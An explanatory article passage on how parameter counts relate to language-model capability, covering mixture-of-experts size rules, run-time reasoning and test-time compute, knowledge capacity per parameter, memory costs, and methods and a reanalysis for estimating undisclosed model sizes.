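For DeepSeek-V3 this gives √(671 × 37) = 158 billion. The corrected Chinchilla formula offers a rough check, because it predicts how the loss of a dense model of any size should compare with that of Llama 3.1 405B. Given DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, the predictions are:

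| Assumed dense size | Predicted loss compared with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| 37 billion (active count) | 3.1% higher |
| 158 billion (geometric mean) | 0.9% higher |
| 671 billion (total count) | 0.3% lower |

DeepSeek-V3's measured loss on the Pile was 1.1% higher, so the geometric mean comes closest by far. The rule is crude, and its close match may be partly luck, because the two models trained on different text and the formula's constants come from DeepMind's data.

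The geometric-mean rule fits the results of Clark and colleagues less well. In their experiments, every other feed-forward block had experts, so a model with 128 experts has about 43 times as many total parameters as active ones. The rule would make its effective size 6.6 times its active parameter count at any scale, but their scaling law gives a factor of about 11 for 5 million active parameters and less than 4 for a billion.

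*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) provides a test that does not involve loss. A probe is a simple program that reads a model's internal numbers, in this case to tell whether a statement is true, and probes on larger dense models make fewer errors. The study had two mixture-of-experts models to compare with dense models of the same family. In probe error, each resembled a dense model whose size was closer, on a logarithmic scale, to the mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count than to its active count. The geometric mean of the two counts is the midpoint on that scale, so the geometric-mean rule would have underestimated the equivalent dense size of both models.

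The geometric mean of total and active parameters also fails across model generations, for the same reason that a single parameter count does. By this measure, Mixtral is equivalent to a dense model with 25 billion parameters, yet it outperformed Llama 2 70B. The measure gives 61 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 158 billion for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is the same size as V3, yet before post-training Flash beats V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. Training compute also ranks these two models in the wrong order, since the 6ND rule gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Flash, about a quarter less than for the original V3.

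Five months after the V4 models, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a model that activates at most 16 billion parameters, a third as many as V4-Pro. The model matched V4-Pro overall before post-training, and it had a lower loss than both V4 models on every text collection that DeepSeek held back for testing.

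## How reasoning at run time raises capability without adding parameters

DeepSeek-R1 has the same design and parameter counts as DeepSeek-V3, which came out a month earlier. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, V3 solved 39.2% of the problems and R1 solved 79.8%. The main difference is that DeepSeek trained R1 to write out its reasoning, often for thousands of tokens, before giving an answer. Every extra token takes another pass through the same parameters, so a model of fixed size can compute for longer by writing more.

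### Chains of thought, repeated attempts and search

A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer a hard problem immediately, it can use only the computation for the few tokens of the answer. Writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, lets it do more computation on the problem, because attention lets each new token draw on all the earlier ones. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) traces the method to 2022, when one group prompted models to write out intermediate steps and another found that the instruction "think step by step" was enough.

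Another method is to let the model try several times. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. But this only helps if there is a way to pick out the right answer. If the answer is a program, running tests may be enough. Otherwise the developer can keep the most common answer, which works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. On AIME 2024, keeping the most common of 64 answers raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9.3% to only 13.4%. A developer can also train a second model, called a verifier, to score the attempts and then keep the best one.

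Search applies the verifier to unfinished answers. In beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and the program keeps the best few. The model then writes several continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

Game-playing programs relied on search long before language models did. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions per second, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025). DeepMind's AlphaGo examined far fewer in the harder game of Go, because it used neural networks trained to propose good moves and judge positions, which replaced some of the search.

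### A small model writing 10,000 tokens

Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, and a model with 70 billion writes 500. By the 2N rule for inference compute, the two answers take:

7 billion parameters: 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

70 billion parameters: 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 500 = 7 × 10¹³ FLOP

The smaller model does twice as much computation to produce its answer, so ranking the two models by parameter count gives the opposite order from ranking them by computation.

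*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2N rule also understates the resources needed for long answers. A model keeps some intermediate results in memory for every token it has processed, and it rereads all of them each time it writes a new token. Total rereading therefore grows with the square of the answer's length. Small models also store a lot for their size. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes to store these results for 32,000 tokens, about three times the size of the model, while Qwen3-32B needs only 8 gigabytes.

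In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases this storage by 18%, so a model ten times larger stores about 1.7 times as much per token. If the two models in the example followed the same pattern, the smaller one would reread about 230 times as much data as the larger one (20² / 1.7, ignoring the prompt). A small model that reasons at length can be much more expensive to run than you would expect from its parameter count.

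### Inference compute against a model 14 times larger

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues ran an early test of whether inference compute can replace parameters. They gave 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark to a version of Google's PaLM 2, and sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. They also fine-tuned one copy of the model to revise its own answers and trained a verifier to score each step of a solution.

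The best method depended on the problem's difficulty. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy problems, while harder ones called for a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Beam search helped on fairly hard problems but made results on easy ones worse as the compute budget grew, because it began to find solutions that scored well only because of flaws in the verifier, such as ones padded with repetitive steps. This is an example of Goodhart's law. By choosing the best method for each difficulty level, Snell and colleagues matched the usual approach of picking the best of many attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute.

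They then compared the model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each problem once. To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute for training and use. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same text, takes M times the compute for both. If the developer keeps the small model and spends the difference on inference, its inference compute can grow by a factor of:

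M + 3 × (M − 1) × (training tokens / tokens in use)

The factor of 3 arises because training takes 6N FLOP per token and use takes 2N. With M = 14, a developer who expects to process 0.16 tokens in use for every training token can give the small model about 258 times its normal compute per answer. This multiple falls to 63 at 0.79 tokens in use per training token, and to 16 at 22 tokens.

The small model generally outperformed the larger one on easy and medium problems, and on some hard ones when expected use was low. The larger model did better on hard problems and under heavy use. On the hardest fifth of problems, no method of using more inference compute helped much. A verifier can't help much if the model almost never produces a correct solution.

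The design favoured the small model in some ways. The larger model got no extra inference compute, and it had 14 times the parameters but no more training text, which is a poor use of training compute according to the Chinchilla results. Snell and colleagues also left out the compute for the 2,048 attempts they used to measure difficulty. Their experiment shows that inference compute can replace parameters on problems a model can already sometimes solve, but it probably overstates how efficiently it does so.

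### How DeepSeek trained R1

Making a model write more does little good if it has not learned to use the extra tokens. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examines a shortcut in which a developer adds the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop, or cuts its reasoning off at a maximum length. With cutoffs, scores rise as the maximum length increases, but only because the shorter limits lower the scores. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can raise the model's best score.

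DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, starting from the pretrained V3 and using reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave each attempt a reward if the final answer was correct, or if the code passed its tests, along with a reward for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. It then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

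advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason a model has to be fairly capable before the training works.

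DeepSeek trained its model on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The rewards did not depend on length, but the answers grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands as the model learned to check its work and try other approaches. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added fine-tuning on readable examples and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The table compares R1's percentage scores with those of the post-trained version of V3.

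| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics contest) | 43.2 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 75.9 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
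| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0 | 63.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The largest gains were in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answers. Factual recall hardly changed overall, which fits Li's finding that facts take up space in the parameters. The gain on real software was modest, which DeepSeek attributes to having done little reinforcement learning there because the tests take so long to run.

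Leaked questions cannot explain R1's improvement over V3 in mathematics. On AIME 2025, which appeared after R1's training, V3 averaged 3.3 correct answers out of 15 and R1 averaged 11.3. The comparison may understate what reasoning added, because DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1, as Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* mentions.

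R1 also uses more tokens on harder problems. On a set of 2024 contest problems, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It averaged 8,793 tokens and solved 61.8% of the problems. GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Voting over 16 GPT-4o attempts barely improved that score, even though 16 attempts use more tokens than R1 did on average.

### How much training compute reasoning is worth

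Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute a model without reasoning would need to match its reasoning counterpart. It fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, it estimated that the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 had the same effect as using about 9 times as much pretraining compute. This estimate assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

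Under the Chinchilla rule, using ten times as much training compute calls for a model about three times larger. Reasoning delivered an improvement similar to that of a tenfold increase in compute, with no added parameters and, by Epoch AI's guess, less than 20% more training compute. But users pay for the extra tokens in every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to longer thinking and half to the reasoning training.

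The exchange rate also varies by task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was four times higher on practice AIME problems than on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suggests that developers find it harder to train for tasks whose answers are hard to check, though it found exceptions.

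A developer who knows how people will use a model can plan for this before training it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term for the number of attempts k to the Chinchilla formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ, where k = inference budget / 2N

Here the loss measures how badly the model does on a task when it has k attempts. A smaller model gets more attempts for the same budget. A model with 7 billion parameters can make ten with the compute that a model with 70 billion uses for a single attempt. The best model is then much smaller than the Chinchilla rule suggests and needs far more than 20 training tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues trained such models and found that they beat models with the Chinchilla ratio, but all of them had fewer than a billion parameters. The calculation also counts a problem as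 solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes a perfect way to pick out the right one.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows how much that assumption matters. It analyses a simplified mathematical model of the same choice and concludes that extra inference compute beats extra training compute when the verifier is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as tasks get harder, much as Snell and colleagues found in practice.

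*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, helped by a verifier, beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, the same 500 problems that Snell and colleagues had used. By the 2N rule, the smaller model could make about 400 attempts with the compute the larger one needs for a single answer, not counting the verifier. A 3-billion-parameter model also beat the 405-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. Both benchmarks consist of mathematics problems with short answers, where repeated attempts work best, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would compare on other work.

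### Where the returns flatten

More inference compute usually keeps helping, but each further gain takes more compute than the last. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated attacks on computer networks. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in tokens produced about the same improvement. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. On public software benchmarks, AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%.

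The gains from extra computation at run time vary by task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) kept rising well past the computing budgets that testers normally use, while other benchmarks showed weaker gains. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that extra computation can lower scores on tests that mainly require a model to perceive what is in an image.

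*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures the slowdown for agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks. It rates their solutions on the Elo scale from chess. The best of ten independent attempts should beat a single attempt ten times out of eleven, which is a gap of 400 Elo points, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. At small budgets, several agents gained more than that because they could build on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all of them gained less on average across the benchmarks, so the extra tokens would have been better used on several fresh attempts than on continuing one long session.

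Extra tokens can also fail to help because an agent keeps refining a poor plan. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents post-trained other models. The trained model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose by one point for every 3.7 million extra tokens the agents used. On AIME 2025, about 14 million extra tokens led to just one more solved problem, which could have been chance.

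Choosing among a model's independent attempts can raise its score only so far. R1's score on AIME 2024 rose from 79.8% with one attempt to 86.7% with a vote, and it solved 90% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. Even with a perfect verifier to pick the answers, scoring above 90% would have required more attempts or a better model.

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open-weight models for *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*. They found that the best method of reasoning at run time depends on the type of model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget. When they used the best method for each case, performance always rose with compute.

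Models may be becoming able to benefit from more compute at run time. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the largest amount of compute per task they used in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Tillman considers the second ability more recent and expects developers to improve it, partly by having several models work together.

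### Larger models often gain more

Several results suggest that small models can't always make up for their size by writing more, so parameter count still matters for reasoning. When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted memory access as well as computation, they found that developers using Qwen3 should first move up to a model with about 14 billion parameters and only then use additional compute for longer reasoning or extra attempts. For models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the threshold was 7 billion. Earlier studies had counted only FLOP, which made small models look more efficient than they were.

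DeepSeek similarly found in training that its early attempts at reinforcement learning, with a dense model of 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model of 16 billion, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size was not the only factor, though. Another 7-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after the same kind of training, while its ordinary post-trained version scored 7.9%.

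Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of size more directly by giving five models distilled from R1 simple tasks of increasing length, such as adding up a list of numbers. The model with 1.5 billion parameters could typically handle a list of about 26 numbers, while the one with 70 billion could handle about 364, which is 14 times the length with 47 times the parameters. The larger models were more reliable, but they did not use systematically fewer tokens to solve a problem of a given length.

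The evidence is mixed. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* finds that among models that also process images, those with 2 to 8 billion parameters gained the most from extra computation, provided they followed instructions well. This may be partly because small models have more room to improve. Distillation has also made small models much better at using long reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score, but the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6%. Within a family of models trained the same way, the gains from more parameters and more inference compute generally add up.

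Better training also raises capability without adding parameters. On one of its simulated networks, AISI gave each model 10 million tokens and counted how many of the 32 steps in an attack it completed. GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. In separate cybersecurity tests, AISI found that newer models also gained more from larger token budgets than older ones. The developers have not published the models' sizes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from added parameters.

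### One model, several levels of capability

Users can now often choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes, each with five or six reasoning-effort settings (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). That makes at least 15 combinations of cost and capability from three sets of parameters. Someone who knew only the three parameter counts could not tell whether the smallest model at its highest setting would outperform the largest at its lowest.

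A benchmark score is incomplete without the token budget used to achieve it. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity tests were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do them. Capability now depends on both the model and its budget, and describing it requires a curve of scores against inference compute. The parameter count helps determine how much compute each token takes and how high the curve goes, but it cannot describe the whole curve.

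## What parameter count still shows, and how hidden model sizes are estimated

Long reasoning helps a model work out an answer but adds little to what it knows. In Bojie Li's tests on obscure facts, turning on reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points across 30 pairs of models, and it didn't help on the hardest questions. Parameter count remains a good guide to how much a model can know and a nearly exact guide to how much memory it needs. Because size limits knowledge and affects running costs, outsiders can estimate a model's undisclosed size from its answers, price and speed.

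### How many facts fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a parameter can hold by training models on biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, then wrote short English biographies from these facts. Because the facts were random, a model could learn them only by storing them, and the researchers could calculate exactly how much information there was to store. A birth date with 67,200 possible values takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits, and one of 300 universities takes about 8. Everything about a person except the name came to 47.6 bits.

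The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and measured the loss only on the names and facts in each sentence. From that loss they calculated the minimum number of bits a model must have stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter at best, whatever their depth and width, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly everything as long as the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Storing facts about ten million invented people, at about 52 bits each including the name, would therefore require a model with about 290 million parameters.

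At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Real models fall short of this limit because most facts appear rarely in the training data and are mixed with a lot of junk text. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. Adding a special marker to the start of each useful passage, similar to putting a website's name at the top, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

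Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 equally likely options and so contained 11 bits, which makes 704 bits for a sequence of 64 tokens. The amount a model had memorized was:

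bits memorized = bits in the data − the model's total loss on the data, in bits

A model that has memorized nothing can only guess, so its loss is 11 bits per token and its measured memorization is zero. If it has memorized every sequence, its loss is zero and all 11 bits per token count as memorized. As the researchers added sequences, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off, at 25.1 million bits (about 36,000 sequences) for a model with 6.86 million parameters.

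The two figures differ mainly because Morris and colleagues counted everything the model had memorized, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn how English sentences work and to link each fact to a person. Repetition may also have contributed. The random-token models trained on about 2 billion sequences, counting repeats, so a model with a dataset just large enough to fill it trained on each sequence tens of thousands of times.

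*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a much lower capacity, about 0.78 bits per parameter, on a different kind of task, in which small transformers memorized random labels. The number of bits per parameter therefore varies with the task, but in all three studies total capacity grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. All three used models far smaller than commercial ones.

Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can keep little of its training text. Llama 3 8B could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 of the 15 trillion tokens it trained on. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorize it until they are full, then start to learn more general patterns.

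The link between size and knowledge also appears in finished models. Among 93 open-weight models, parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in scores on Bojie Li's test of obscure facts. It accounted for only 52% among 30 models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where better training has raised scores at every size. Parameter count can therefore still help a buyer guess which of two unfamiliar models will recall more facts, but it is a much weaker guide to their reasoning ability.

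### Memory for a trillion parameters

A model's memory needs follow directly from its total parameter count:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter. They can then round the parameters to fewer bits, which is called quantization. The table shows the effects of quantization on a model with a trillion parameters. It assumes Nvidia H200 chips, which each have 141 gigabytes of memory and cost $3 per hour, by Erdil's figure. The last row extends Allen-Zhu and Li's results far beyond the model sizes they tested.

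| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the parameters | 2 terabytes | 1 terabyte | 0.5 terabytes |
| H200 chips needed | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| Cost per hour | $45 | $24 | $12 |
| Most knowledge it could store | 2 trillion bits | 2 trillion bits | 0.7 trillion bits |

These are minimum figures, because the chips also need room for the intermediate results of every conversation. A company can run a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits on two ordinary eight-chip servers for about $35,000 a month. If it keeps conversations short, it can use one server for half that price. At 4 bits, a single server has plenty of room. Hardly anyone could run such a model at home, but a model with 8 billion parameters takes only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is free to download, but it takes 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, so running it requires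 at least ten H200s.

Quantization can also reduce how much a model knows. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding parameters to 8 bits made almost no difference, even in models already storing as much knowledge as they could, while rounding to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. A developer with one terabyte of memory could therefore store more facts in a trillion parameters at 8 bits than in two trillion at 4 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models only after training, and preparing a model for 4 bits during training may reduce the loss.

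The total parameter count is still the first number to check when planning to run an open-weight model, because even the inactive parameters of a mixture-of-experts model take up memory.

### Estimating size from price and speed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, but anyone can see what they charge and how fast their models generate text. Speed depends on size because chips have to read a model's parameters from memory for every token they produce. A server with eight H200s can read about 38 terabytes per second. If a dense model takes up 200 gigabytes, the server can read it at most 192 times per second, which limits a user to 192 tokens per second. For a one-terabyte model, the limit is 38 tokens per second.

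A company can lower its costs by serving many users at once, since one pass through the parameters then produces a token for each of them, but each user's answer arrives more slowly. Estimating a model's size therefore requires looking at both price and speed, because a large model can be fast or cheap, but it's hard to make it both.

Erdil, then at Epoch AI, applied this reasoning to the models available in December 2024.

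| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

GPT-4o was faster and cheaper than the earlier GPT-4 models, which suggested that it was much smaller. Erdil estimated its size by using an Epoch AI model of running costs to calculate the cost per token of GPT-4, and of scaled-down versions of it, at different speeds on H200s. OpenAI presumably charges more than its chips cost, but outsiders don't know how much more, so Erdil considered a range of markups. GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to comfortably generate over 100 tokens per second at its price. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which Erdil gave as around 200 billion.

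Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 2, so GPT-4o could have between 100 billion and 400 billion parameters. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the estimate relies on a figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 that OpenAI has never confirmed. Using scaled-down versions of GPT-4 also assumes that GPT-4o activates a similar share of its parameters. If it activates a smaller share, it could have more parameters in total and still run as fast.

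For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Erdil guessed about 400 billion. At the model's price and speed, Anthropic might just have covered the cost of running a model as large as GPT-4 with a very efficient setup, but it probably charges well above cost, which suggests a smaller model. Erdil also considered that the model hardly slowed down on texts of 100,000 tokens. That is weak evidence of size, because speed on long texts also depends on how attention works. Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude* finds that response times grow much closer to linearly with text length for newer Claude models than for the GPT models, and suggests that Anthropic has reduced the computation attention requires on long texts.

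*Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, by Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, found that input prices tend to rise with parameter count among models of known size. Prices change for other reasons too. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Willison (2026), a developer who tracks model prices. That cut doesn't show that the model shrank by a fifth. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same as GPT-6.2 Astra, and its predecessor cost the same as GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the two companies watch each other's prices as well as their own costs. Both new models cost four times as much as GPT-4o did in 2024, but nobody can infer their relative sizes from that because the chips differ and the markups are unknown.

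### Estimating size from obscure facts

Bojie Li's method estimates a model's size from what it knows rather than from its price or speed. If every fact takes up space, a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters. Li used six models of increasing ability to sort the 1,400 questions into seven levels of 200. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, the fifth had about a trillion, and the sixth was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. A question went into the third level, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh level contained the questions that none of the six could answer.

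The first level includes a question about the capital of Portugal, and the fourth includes one about the year National Pingtung University of Education was founded (1940). Many of the hardest questions are about a little-known computer scientist, and the answer must include the person's field and one paper, institution or colleague connected with them.

In the first version of the study, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, with half a point for some partly correct answers. Li averaged the scores within each level and then across the seven levels. Plotting the result against size for 89 open-weight models gave a nearly straight line:

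score = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132

To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solved this for the parameters:

parameters in billions = 10^((score − 0.132) / 0.147)

A score of 0.72 gives an estimate of 10 trillion parameters, while a score of 0.67 gives 4.6 trillion, so small choices in scoring can change the estimate by more than half. The largest model used to fit the line had 1.6 trillion parameters, and any estimate above that assumes the line stays straight.

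Li's line put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 3.2 trillion to 29 trillion. The figure spread on Twitter, and two readers, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran the analysis using Li's published code.

### The reanalysis

Benjamin and Lawrence found that, contrary to the paper's description, the code raised a model's score for a level to zero when wrong answers had pushed it below zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often when they lack the answer. It raised the scores of models with under a billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, and those of models with over 500 billion from 0.51 to 0.57.

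Raising the small models' scores flattened the line, so the same gain in score implied many more parameters. In Li's version, adding 0.1 to a model's score multiplied its estimated size by 4.8, compared with 2.3 without the change to negative scores. This difference caused most of the drop in the estimates for the largest models.

The other problem was that some questions were ambiguous. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two scientists with a fair number of citations. Benjamin and Lawrence removed the 131 questions they had flagged and refitted the line. The table shows the results in billions of parameters, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

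| Model | Actual size | Li's first estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 113 (38–338) | 145 (25–827) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 589 (196–1,767) | 564 (99–3,215) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 424 (141–1,272) | 760 (133–4,332) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 (1,040–9,362) | 680 (119–3,878) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | undisclosed | 4,042 (1,347–12,126) | 1,132 (199–6,452) |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 9,659 (3,220–28,977) | 1,458 (256–8,311) |

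The corrections lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They also widened its range, with the top going from 9 times the bottom to 32 times. The corrected estimates are closer to the truth for three of the four models of known size, but this is a weak test because the Qwen and Kimi models had also helped sort the questions into levels. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters, yet the corrected estimate for R1 is still a third higher.

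Benjamin and Lawrence don't believe the 1.5 trillion figure either, and present it as evidence that the method depends too heavily on arbitrary choices. But they accept the basic finding, because the scores of open-weight models rose with size at about the same rate in every reasonable group they tried. They also agree with Li that mixture-of-experts models store about as much knowledge as their total parameter count suggests, and far more than their active count suggests. A knowledge test should therefore indicate a model's total count, while price and speed also depend on how many parameters the model uses for each token. The two methods could give different estimates for a sparse model without either being wrong.

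In a reply to the post *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days. Li then listed ten estimates of GPT-5.5's size, using different scoring rules and groups of models. The estimates ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest".

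Li has since revised the paper. The new version doesn't penalize wrong answers, so scores can no longer be negative, and it leaves out 89 unclear questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. But because it counts refusals as wrong answers, it underestimates the size of cautious models. With reasoning turned off, the estimates for three successive versions of Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion to 538 billion to 236 billion, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. A knowledge test can show roughly whether a model has 100 billion parameters or several trillion, but it can't reliably rank two leading models by size.

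### Frontier sizes since GPT-4

Known and estimated sizes suggest that leading models grew until GPT-4, shrank in 2023 and 2024, and then grew again. Part of the evidence for the shrinking is that by December 2024, two open-weight models, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), scored higher on Artificial Analysis' index than the original GPT-4. The table lists total parameters and separates developers' disclosed sizes from outsiders' estimates.

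| Date | Model | Disclosed size | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | | 1.8 trillion |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | | 200 billion (price and speed) |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 400 billion (price and speed) |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | | 1.3 trillion (corrected knowledge test) |
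| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max-Preview | over 1 trillion | |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | 1.5 trillion (corrected knowledge test) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | |

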